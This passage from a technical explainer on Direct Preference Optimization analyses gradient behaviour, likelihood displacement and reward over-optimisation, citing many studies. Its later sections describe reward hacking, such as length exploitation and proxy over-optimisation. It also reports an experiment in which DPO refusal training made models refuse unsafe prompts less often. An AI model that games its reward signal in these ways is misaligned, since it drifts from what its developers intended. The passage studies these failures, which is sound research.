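The probability gradient is misleading because it is huge even for ordinary responses. Before DPO, the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model that Yan and colleagues trained gave rejected responses from its own model family an average log-probability of −0.94 per token. At that rate, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸². With β = 0.1, the probability gradient would be about 10⁸⁰ on the first step, for both preferred and rejected responses. If updates scaled with this gradient, DPO would fail from the start.

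Several papers nevertheless claim that the parameter gradient explodes too. *InfoPO* (2025) states that its norm becomes extremely large as π(y_l) goes to zero. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) write that the 1/π(y_l) term causes unbounded updates, but the parameter gradient they give elsewhere in the paper contains only the sigmoid weight and the two log-probability gradients. The claim would hold if the probabilities were stored in a table and gradient descent updated them directly, but language models don't work that way.

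Yan and colleagues also plot gradients from a real DPO run on mathematics problems. The gradient for rejected responses is far larger than for preferred ones and keeps rising, while the gradient for preferred responses barely changes. But these are again derivatives with respect to probability, so their ratio is the ratio of the two probabilities. In the same training setting, the 33-billion-parameter model's average log-probability for rejected responses fell only from −0.3634 to −0.3670 per token. Over 500 tokens, that change makes 1/π(y_l) about six times larger.

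### The comparison with reward models

According to Yan and colleagues, reward models do not have the 3D-properties. A reward model trained on the same pairs has the loss −ln σ(d), where d = r(y_w) − r(y_l). Its gradient is −σ(−d) with respect to the preferred response's reward and +σ(−d) with respect to the rejected one's. Both have magnitude σ(−d), which never exceeds 1.

This compares a gradient in rewards with a gradient in probabilities. DPO has rewards too, the implicit ones, and its gradients with respect to them are −σ(−X) and +σ(−X), which is the same formula. The conversion also works in the other direction. Define v = exp(r/β), the factor by which the RLHF optimum multiplies a reference probability before normalising. In terms of v, the reward model's loss is

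L = ln[1 + (v_l/v_w)^β]

and its gradient with respect to v_l is proportional to v_l^(β−1) when v_l is small. It diverges for β below 1, just as DPO's does. Ma and colleagues make the same switch when they define balance by derivatives with respect to probability and then call the reward model's loss balanced because its derivatives with respect to reward are equal.

The experimental comparison needs a separate explanation. Yan and colleagues trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model on the same preference data, and measured how often each ranked the preferred response higher. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, DPO's accuracy fluctuated noticeably while the reward model's stayed steady. When trained on mathematics problems, DPO reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs in the second epoch with a very small loss,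 which they interpreted as overfitting.

The curves are evidence that DPO was less stable in this setup, but an exploding gradient is an unlikely cause. The weight on a pair follows directly from its loss:

σ(−X) = 1 − exp(−L)

The gradient weights were small when the overfitting appeared, since a loss of 0.01 means a weight of about 0.01. The two models also compute scores differently, because a reward model produces one number for a finished response, whereas DPO adds up log-ratios over every token. It is also unclear how closely the training settings matched, since the paper's appendix gives the DPO learning rate as both 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. PPO beat DPO on six of seven measures for writing poems and slogans, but that result compares whole training methods and can't isolate the gradient's effect.

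### Is the gradient unbalanced between the two responses?

Even without an explosion, DPO might push much harder on one response than on the other. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the preferred response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the gradient with respect to probability is five times larger for the rejected response. They take this as a sign that DPO mainly learns to avoid bad answers, but acknowledge that its gradients with respect to log-probability are balanced by construction.

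When the rejected response is already the less likely of the two, a DPO step can raise the preferred response's probability by more than it lowers the rejected one's. For example, if every response has its own logit, a step might raise the preferred logit by 0.1 and lower the rejected one by 0.1. The preferred probability then rises from 0.10 to 0.1096 and the rejected one falls from 0.02 to 0.0179, so the gain is more than four times the loss.

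On the log scale, the rejected response moves slightly faster here, and the difference widens as the preferred response nears certainty. When the preferred response has probability 0.9 and the rejected one 0.02, the rejected log-probability falls about 16 times as fast as the preferred one rises. This supports part of what Yan and colleagues observed, but it happens because a probability of 0.9 has little room left to grow. Whole responses from a language model are usually so unlikely that this limit hardly matters.

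Ma and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to correct the imbalance in DPO's probability gradients, though removing it should help if it is what destabilises training. They calculate that full balance would require multiplying the preferred response's gradient by roughly π(y_w)/π(y_l), which often makes the gradient too large for stable training. They therefore tried a version based on the logarithm of that ratio, with limits on its size. Its symmetric form, which can also reduce the preferred response's gradient, made the validation loss jump suddenly. On a safety dataset, it scored slightly worse than DPO for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A milder reweighting, Balanced-DPO, improved both scores.

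Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues found something similar with AdaDPO, which multiplies the preferred response's coefficient by a probability ratio averaged over tokens, up to a ceiling. At β = 0.01, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.2% with a ceiling of 2, but 34.9% with a ceiling of 10, which allows a fuller correction. They also report unstable training with ceilings above 5. When both methods were tuned, AdaDPO's best result was 48.3% and DPO's was 46.4%, each with a reported standard deviation of 1.8 points. Some reweighting may well help, but neither set of results suggests that equal probability gradients are the right goal.

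The parameter gradients can also be unequal, and this imbalance does affect updates. When a rejected token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit rises about tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.99, but it can't go above 1. Preferred tokens contribute less and less as they become nearly certain. The norm of ∇ ln π(y_l) can therefore become larger than the norm of ∇ ln π(y_w), even though DPO gives both the same weight.

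How each log-probability changes depends on these norms and on how far the two gradients overlap. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the changes for a small step as

Δ ln π(y_w) ≈ C (‖∇ ln π(y_w)‖² − ⟨∇ ln π(y_w), ∇ ln π(y_l)⟩)

Δ ln π(y_l) ≈ C (⟨∇ ln π(y_w), ∇ ln π(y_l)⟩ − ‖∇ ln π(y_l)‖²)

where C is the learning rate times βσ(−X), and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures the overlap. Jian and colleagues tracked the terms in parentheses while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The term for the rejected response stayed negative throughout. The term for the preferred response started positive and later turned negative, in line with an early rise and later fall in its log-probability.

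### What can still make training unstable

Subtracting one of these changes from the other gives the growth in the log-ratio gap after one step at learning rate η:

Δh ≈ η β σ(−X) ‖∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l)‖²

The weight and β are bounded, but the norm depends on the network and the responses, and the change in the gap scales with the norm squared. Each response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses can produce larger norms. If all the token gradients pointed the same way, doubling the length of both responses would quadruple the change in the gap. In practice they don't align perfectly, but one step can still change the gap much more for a long pair than for a short one.

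Some training recipes average log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the standard DPO runs sum over tokens, but the runs on OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, divide each log-ratio by the response's length and set β = 5. At the start of training, this gives each token in a 50-token response the same weight as standard DPO with β = 0.1, and each token in a 500-token response a tenth of that weight. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues also switched to per-token averages for their adaptive ratio, because small differences per token added up over long responses and made training less stable.

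The learning rate multiplies whatever gradient remains. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied it together with β for several Qwen3 models. At 4 billion parameters, they estimate that the best setting would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. The worst settings left the model below its starting point, so a bad choice can undo the whole benefit of DPO even if the gradient doesn't diverge.

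The loss curve may not show such a mistake. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with twice the β and half the learning rate. This kept the product of the two settings the same, and under plain gradient descent that product controls how fast the margin grows. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergence from the reference model differed by a factor of about three.

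Most DPO runs also include two safeguards against large gradients. The first, gradient clipping, scales down the gradient of a whole batch when its norm exceeds a limit, often 1. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a single pair with a very large gradient can still dominate the batch's gradient.

The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's smoothed gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, even a huge isolated spike moves a parameter by only about 3.2 times the learning rate on that step. Multiplying all gradients by a constant barely changes the steps, unless the gradients are so small that Adam's stabilising constant, usually 10⁻⁸, becomes significant. Kruzhilov calculates that gradients are well above this level for β between 0.01 and 0.2. This rescaling also lets Adam keep widening the margins of pairs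 the model has already learned.

### Recorded gradient norms

Few papers publish the norm of the parameter gradient during DPO. Tan doesn't report it, and Yan and colleagues plot derivatives with respect to probability instead. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures the variation in gradient norms across easier and harder pairs, and separates the part due to the sigmoid weight from the part due to the log-probability gradients. That helps to order training examples, but variance across pairs doesn't show whether gradients explode as training proceeds.

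At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the gradient should be proportional to β. Kruzhilov reports that with Qwen3-4B on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, the mean absolute gradient per parameter at the start was 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005, 8.37 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.001 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. Over a twentyfold range of β, the initial gradients divided by β agreed to within about 2%.

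Gradients did grow later in some runs. Kruzhilov tabulates the global norm before clipping for two runs with Adam, both at extremely small β:

| Model and data | β | Early norm | Late norm | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 2.7B, Helpful and Harmless | 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 | about 5,900-fold |
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0013 | about 15-fold |

The sigmoid weight can account for at most a doubling. Nearly all the growth must come from the log-probability gradients, so these can grow a great deal as the policy moves. Part of the increase may reflect better agreement between the pairs in a batch, because the logged norm is that of the batch-averaged gradient. Even so, both late norms are far below a clipping limit of 1. The more obvious problem at such small β was that the gradients were too weak at the start, and the loss stayed near ln 2 while the policy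 barely moved.

Kruzhilov finds that at larger β, the shrinking sigmoid weight counteracts this growth. In the HelpSteer3 runs, gradient norms rose during training at every β shown, most sharply at β = 0.002. That run also ended further from the reference model than the run at β = 0.01, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token compared with 0.54. Kruzhilov attributes the difference to how soon the weight becomes negligible at each β, and sees no need to assume an instability.

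These records fit the parameter formula well, but they don't show how large gradients become in every DPO run. The two tabulated runs used β values at least a thousand times smaller than the usual range. A direct test of the explosion claim would be to log the parameter gradient for individual pairs and the probability of each rejected response at β = 0.1.

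## Why can the preferred response lose probability during training?

In likelihood displacement, the preferred response becomes less likely although every DPO step includes a push to make it more likely.

### Two policies with the same loss

The DPO loss permits displacement because it depends only on how the odds between the two responses change. The table compares the RLHF optimum from the running example, where β = 1, with the policy that has the same loss on A and B but mostly answers C:

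| Policy | A | B | C | Population DPO loss | Expected reward | KL divergence | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.500 | 1.109 | 0.193 | 0.916 |
| Displaced policy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.500 | 0.069 | 1.954 | −1.885 |

The displaced policy makes A ten times less likely than the reference model does and B forty times less likely, so the odds of A against B still rise fourfold.

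The preferred response should sometimes lose probability, because it can be the better of two mediocre responses and still be worse than a third. Suppose someone labels B as preferred to C, although the two have equal rewards. The RLHF optimum raises a response's probability only if its reward exceeds β ln Z, which is 0.916 in this example. B's reward is below that, so its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.16.

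The harm from displacement depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The displacement in the policy above is catastrophic because C is worse than A. If C were a rewording of A with the same reward, the same probabilities would give an expected reward of 1.372, close to the maximum of 1.386. The KL divergence would still be 1.954, so even benign displacement can leave the policy far from the RLHF optimum. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic.

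### One prompt, one token

Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to large datasets, limited model capacity, long responses or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement can occur without these factors. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate with a single token whether it agreed. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time.

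The preferred token lost probability in every run. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
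| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; several spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |

The largest drop in the preferred response's probability was benign, because Llama-3-8B moved from one way of writing "yes" to others. Catastrophic displacement, in which probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning, appeared when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

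Razin and colleagues found similar drops in the preferred response's probability in models without the supervised stage and when they replaced DPO with IPO. IPO's target margin is finite, so an infinite target can't be the cause of displacement. These experiments trained repeatedly on a single prompt, which is unusual, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

### How a push on one token moves the others

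A language model converts the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, h. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding W, and the token's logit is the inner product of W and h. For single-token responses, the difference in log-probability is therefore

ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l) = ⟨W_w − W_l, h⟩

Gradient descent widens the gap between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' logits by moving the hidden state h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the logit of every other token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩, so logits rise for tokens whose unembeddings point in that direction.

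Suppose the relevant part of each unembedding is a single number on a scale from negative to affirmative, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. The direction from Never to No is positive, which is also the direction of Yes. If h moves two units in that direction and everything else stays fixed, the logits of Never and No fall by 4 and 2, while that of Yes rises by 2. Starting from probabilities of 0.05 for Never, 0.85 for No and 0.10 for Yes, the new probabilities are about 0.001, 0.135 and 0.864. The odds of No against Never have risen from 17 to about 126, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers Yes.

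Training also moves the unembedding W_w towards h and W_l away from it. The change in W_w raises the preferred token's logit in proportion to ‖h‖², which counteracts displacement. Razin and colleagues derive the net effect and find that the preferred token's log-probability is more likely to fall when ⟨W_w, W_l⟩ is large, and when tokens that are already likely align with W_w − W_l.

The analysis treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and assumes very small steps. A real network computes its embeddings from shared weights, so the theorems describe a tendency but can't predict how a whole training run will go.

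### Similar responses and the CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings also affect whether the preferred response loses probability. Each token of the rejected response has a hidden embedding computed from the prompt and the preceding tokens. Lowering that token's probability changes the unembeddings in the direction of this hidden embedding. If the hidden embeddings of the preferred response point in a similar direction, its tokens are likely to lose probability as well.

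The exact effect is a weighted sum of inner products between hidden embeddings, with weights between −2 and 2 that depend on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that the weights were mostly positive in practice. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is zero if the two sums are equal and −‖H_w‖² if they are orthogonal. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

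To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked all the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, took 512 pairs from around each of five percentiles, and ran DPO on each subset separately. In every model they tried, training on higher-scoring subsets produced larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, and training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between responses and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls. IPO again gave similar results.

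The score may work partly because it reflects response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a version of the score that corrects for length.

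### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most serious example of displacement comes from a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were the same type, a separate reward model ranked them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its prompts.

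On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training included no competing objective, such as helpfulness, that might explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring No over Never. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, the refusal rate still dropped, even though every preferred response was a refusal. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop.

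Changing the data solved the problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly well, but keeping more lowered the rates again. DPO also raised the probability of the preferred responses when the pairs came from a more varied set of models and were labeled by humans. Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the drop too, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

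This is strong evidence that displacement can make training do the opposite of what was intended, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, since the models were small and the pairs unusually similar. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the falling probabilities to the push down on the rejected response. In the single-token case, a gradient step of size 1 that only lowers the rejected token's log-probability reduces its logit by 1 − p_l and raises the logit of every other token k by p_k, where p_l and p_k are the tokens' probabilities before the step. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most. In the table below, the rejected token starts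 at 1%, and the last column adds an equal push up on the preferred token.

| Token | Before | Push down only | Push down and push up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.492 |
| Preferred | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.477 |
| Other | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

When the step only pushes down the rejected token, the most likely token gains 0.094 in probability. The rejected token started at only 0.010, so most of that gain comes from the other two tokens, including the preferred one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the distribution is sharply peaked. If the rejected token is instead the most likely one, the same step lowers it from 0.70 to 0.58 and raises all the others. Squeezing should be worse when the responses come from people or other models, because the policy usually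 gives such responses low probabilities.

But DPO also pushes the preferred token up, which removes the squeeze because the p_k terms cancel. In the last column, the preferred token's probability rises to 0.477. Razin and colleagues prove that this probability can never fall when h is fixed and each response is a single token. Squeezing therefore can't explain the results of their one-token experiments, in which h moves.

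Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts that the effects cancel for one token but argues that they don't cancel over a whole response. Once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the push up on one and the push down on the other act on different distributions. Ren tested this on random sequences, using a small model with fixed random features that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. Training only on preferred sequences flattened the model's predictions, while training on both preferred and rejected sequences made them more peaked. This shows that squeezing can occur despite the push up, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in the preferred response's probability squeezing causes in a large language model.

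Experiments on language models fit this account. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probabilities of many responses to 500 training prompts, including the preferred and rejected responses, rewordings of both, unrelated answers and scrambled words. As DPO continued, all of them lost probability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for programming tasks.

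To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. In one run, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sensible response together, so the rise shows that the predictions became more peaked, not that one particular response became more likely. More peaked predictions may also make a model repeat phrases.

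Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken the squeeze by fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The result supports their account, but the extra fine-tuning changes the starting policy and the reference model in other ways that could affect quality.

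### Gradient entanglement

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* describes displacement in terms of the overlap between the two responses' gradients. Its formulas for a small DPO step imply that the preferred response loses probability when

⟨∇ ln π(y_w), ∇ ln π(y_l)⟩ > ‖∇ ln π(y_w)‖²

Suppose the squared gradient norms are 1 for the preferred response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 1.2. The preferred log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, in units of the step size. The gap grows by 2.6 even though both fall. If the preferred response had the larger norm instead, both could rise, which would be a problem when the aim is to stop a model from giving the rejected response.

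The paper calls this dependence gradient entanglement. It describes the same process as the embedding account, but more generally. The condition specifies when an update will lower the preferred response's probability, and similar embeddings are one reason the overlap can be large.

Shared wording can also make the preferred response less likely. Consider the responses "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", with the first preferred. DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, then before weighting, the upward push on the logit of "sentiment" is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the downward push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the network treats the two contexts almost identically, the net push is downward in both. Each further shared token can add to the fall, and the total may outweigh the gain on "Positive" itself. The net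 push is downward here because the model predicts the shared word better after the preferred token. If it predicted the word better after the rejected token, the net push would be upward.

Experiments with GPT-2 small agreed with this analysis. The preferred response gained probability when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost some probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and more when they continued with a longer shared phrase. The one-token result differs from that of Razin and colleagues, whose preferred tokens always lost probability, even when the rejected token had the opposite meaning. They used other models and trained on one prompt at a time, and either difference could have affected the result. The two results suggest that displacement can happen with single tokens but doesn't always.

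### How large a fall to expect

In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument that some fall is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If that works perfectly, the preferred responses look like samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio is

E[ln π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] ≈ Σ π_ref(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

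A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy changes. The average implicit reward is β times this average. This KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which averages over the policy's own responses.

In the running example, even the RLHF optimum has a negative average, −0.223, because B and C lose more on the log scale than A gains. The average is −2.403 for the displaced policy, which answers C 94% of the time. The argument therefore explains why the average falls, but it doesn't mean that a fall of any size is acceptable.

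The argument also depends on how closely the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference model. In the refusal experiment, the models generated both responses, and the preferred ones were selected in a way that favoured refusals. A policy could have made those preferred responses more likely while moving away from the reference model. The argument also can't account for the one-token runs without supervised fine-tuning.

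On held-out summarisation data, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose and then fell as the preferred responses became less likely. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be harmful and are even necessary for improvement. The curves support the first claim, because win rates improved while likelihoods were starting to fall, but they don't establish that the fall is necessary, since likelihoods and win rates both change during training and neither need cause the other.

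### Do both probabilities fall to escape a large gradient?

Another explanation, proposed by Tan, is that both probabilities fall because this moves the policy away from the very large gradient near a rejected probability of zero. But gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of the gradient. The gradient Tan describes is also taken with respect to probability, and the factor that makes it diverge cancels in the gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

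Lowering both probabilities would not keep the derivative from growing. The derivative of the loss with respect to π(y_l) is βσ(−X)/π(y_l), so if both responses become ten times less likely, the margin X and the loss stay the same while the derivative becomes ten times larger. A diverging derivative also does not always make the preferred response less likely. In the single-token case with a fixed hidden embedding and β below 1, the derivative diverges as the rejected token's probability approaches zero, but the preferred token's probability never falls.

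A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to an oversized gradient from rejected responses that are already unlikely. The logit gradients for preferred and rejected tokens can be very unequal when the tokens follow different text. Because both responses depend on the same model parameters, the larger gradient can lower the preferred response's probability. However, neither logit gradient can exceed β, and both shrink as the margin grows.

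## What is reward hacking when there is no separate reward model?

In ordinary RLHF, reward hacking has a clear meaning because the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses are separate quantities. DPO trains no reward model, so the policy has no outside score to exploit. In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues accept that "reward hacking" isn't well defined for DPO and similar methods, but they and others still use the term for several different failures.

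### Over-optimisation against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy optimises a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

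They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the true reward gained is

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

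Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher true scores. A KL penalty made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping, but did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

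Random error in the proxy can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, the true reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. The fall suggests another kind of error, such as overrating responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

### The policy as its own proxy

In DPO, the nearest thing to a proxy score is the implicit reward, β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which changes with every update to the policy π. The RLHF optimum for a reward r gives each response y the weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and substituting the implicit reward for r reduces this weight to π(y). Every policy is therefore the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, however good or bad the policy is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses this fact to extend results about explicit reward models to DPO.

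The average implicit reward that a policy earns on its own responses is

Σ π(y) β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The table applies this to the running example with β = 1, including the displaced policy that answers C 94% of the time.

| Policy | Expected true reward | Expected implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.693 | 0 |
| RLHF optimum | 1.109 | 0.193 |
| Displaced policy | 0.069 | 1.954 |

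The displaced policy's implicit reward is ten times that of the optimum, although its true reward is close to zero. But the implicit reward in the last column only measures KL divergence. Studies of DPO therefore tend to plot quality against KL divergence and check separately whether the loss on preference pairs is still improving.

A large KL divergence can occur without reward hacking. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to responses that the data don't support, then optimised a policy against it without a KL penalty. On a summarisation task, the policy moved far from the data but still performed about as well as DPO or better.

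Overshooting the RLHF optimum isn't necessarily reward hacking either. A policy that always answers A goes well past the optimum, but its expected reward is 1.386, the highest possible. Exaggerating a correct preference increases KL divergence for little gain in reward, but it doesn't make the answers worse. Quality falls only if probability moves to worse responses, either because the labels were misleading or because the loss did not constrain those responses.

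*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) divides reward hacking in DPO into length exploitation, where responses grow longer without getting better, and exploitation of other out-of-distribution responses. It also counts suppressing rejected responses as an implicit form of hacking. Tan uses the term more loosely for a fall in the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, and attributes this to large gradients. This fall can be harmless, and it doesn't necessarily improve the loss.

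### Win rates that rise and then fall

The main evidence that DPO over-optimises comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they compared three losses. In terms of the margin X, these are

DPO: −ln σ(X)

IPO: (X − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − X)

SLiC's hinge loss has zero gradient on a pair once the margin reaches 1. The researchers tried seven values of β and trained for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

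For all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that allowed large departures from the reference model, the win rate usually peaked about a quarter of the way through the pass, then declined as KL divergence kept growing. With a batch size of 128, that peak came at about step 180, soon after the learning rate reached its full value at step 150. Checkpoints were sparse, so this timing is approximate.

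At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than larger models did, performed worse and over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation. Models trained with IPO declined less than those trained with DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

IPO's advantage is what we would expect if an unlimited target margin were part of the problem, but IPO also kept the KL divergence lower at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from staying closer to the reference model. SLiC's loss does not push a pair's margin beyond 1, yet its results were similar to DPO's, which makes it harder to attribute the whole problem to the unlimited target.

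Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The fit confirms that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but it doesn't show that DPO and reward models fail by the same mechanism.

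Each win rate is also noisy, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for 256 prompts and a true win rate near 50%. The pattern is more convincing than any single point because it recurs across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. All of these models are small by current standards, and the largest was the least affected.

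*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead treats the problem in DPO as overfitting to the preference data. It distinguishes this from reward-model over-optimisation because DPO never scores newly generated responses. The distinction has some merit, but memorising repeated examples can't explain a peak a quarter of the way through the first pass, when the model has seen no pair twice. The policy could still have learned misleading patterns that many pairs share.

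### Length and other easy features

Length is the best-known pattern of this kind. People and AI judges often prefer longer answers, so a policy can lower its loss by learning to write more. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO kept lengthening responses after win rates had stopped improving.

One remedy, R-DPO, adds a length term to the loss. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives it as

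L = −ln σ(X + αΔ)

where Δ is the length of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer, the weight on the pair at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It raised length-adjusted win rates, but the model still over-optimised, perhaps more than before. *Reward Bias Substitution* offers a possible explanation, which is that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. The Pythia results fit that explanation, although Rafailov and colleagues did not identify which other features the model might have exploited.

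They also tested how well length alone predicts the implicit reward. For responses that each model wrote to held-out prompts, they fitted

ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = γ|y| + error

where |y| is the response's length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models, and more in models that stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies on simpler features.

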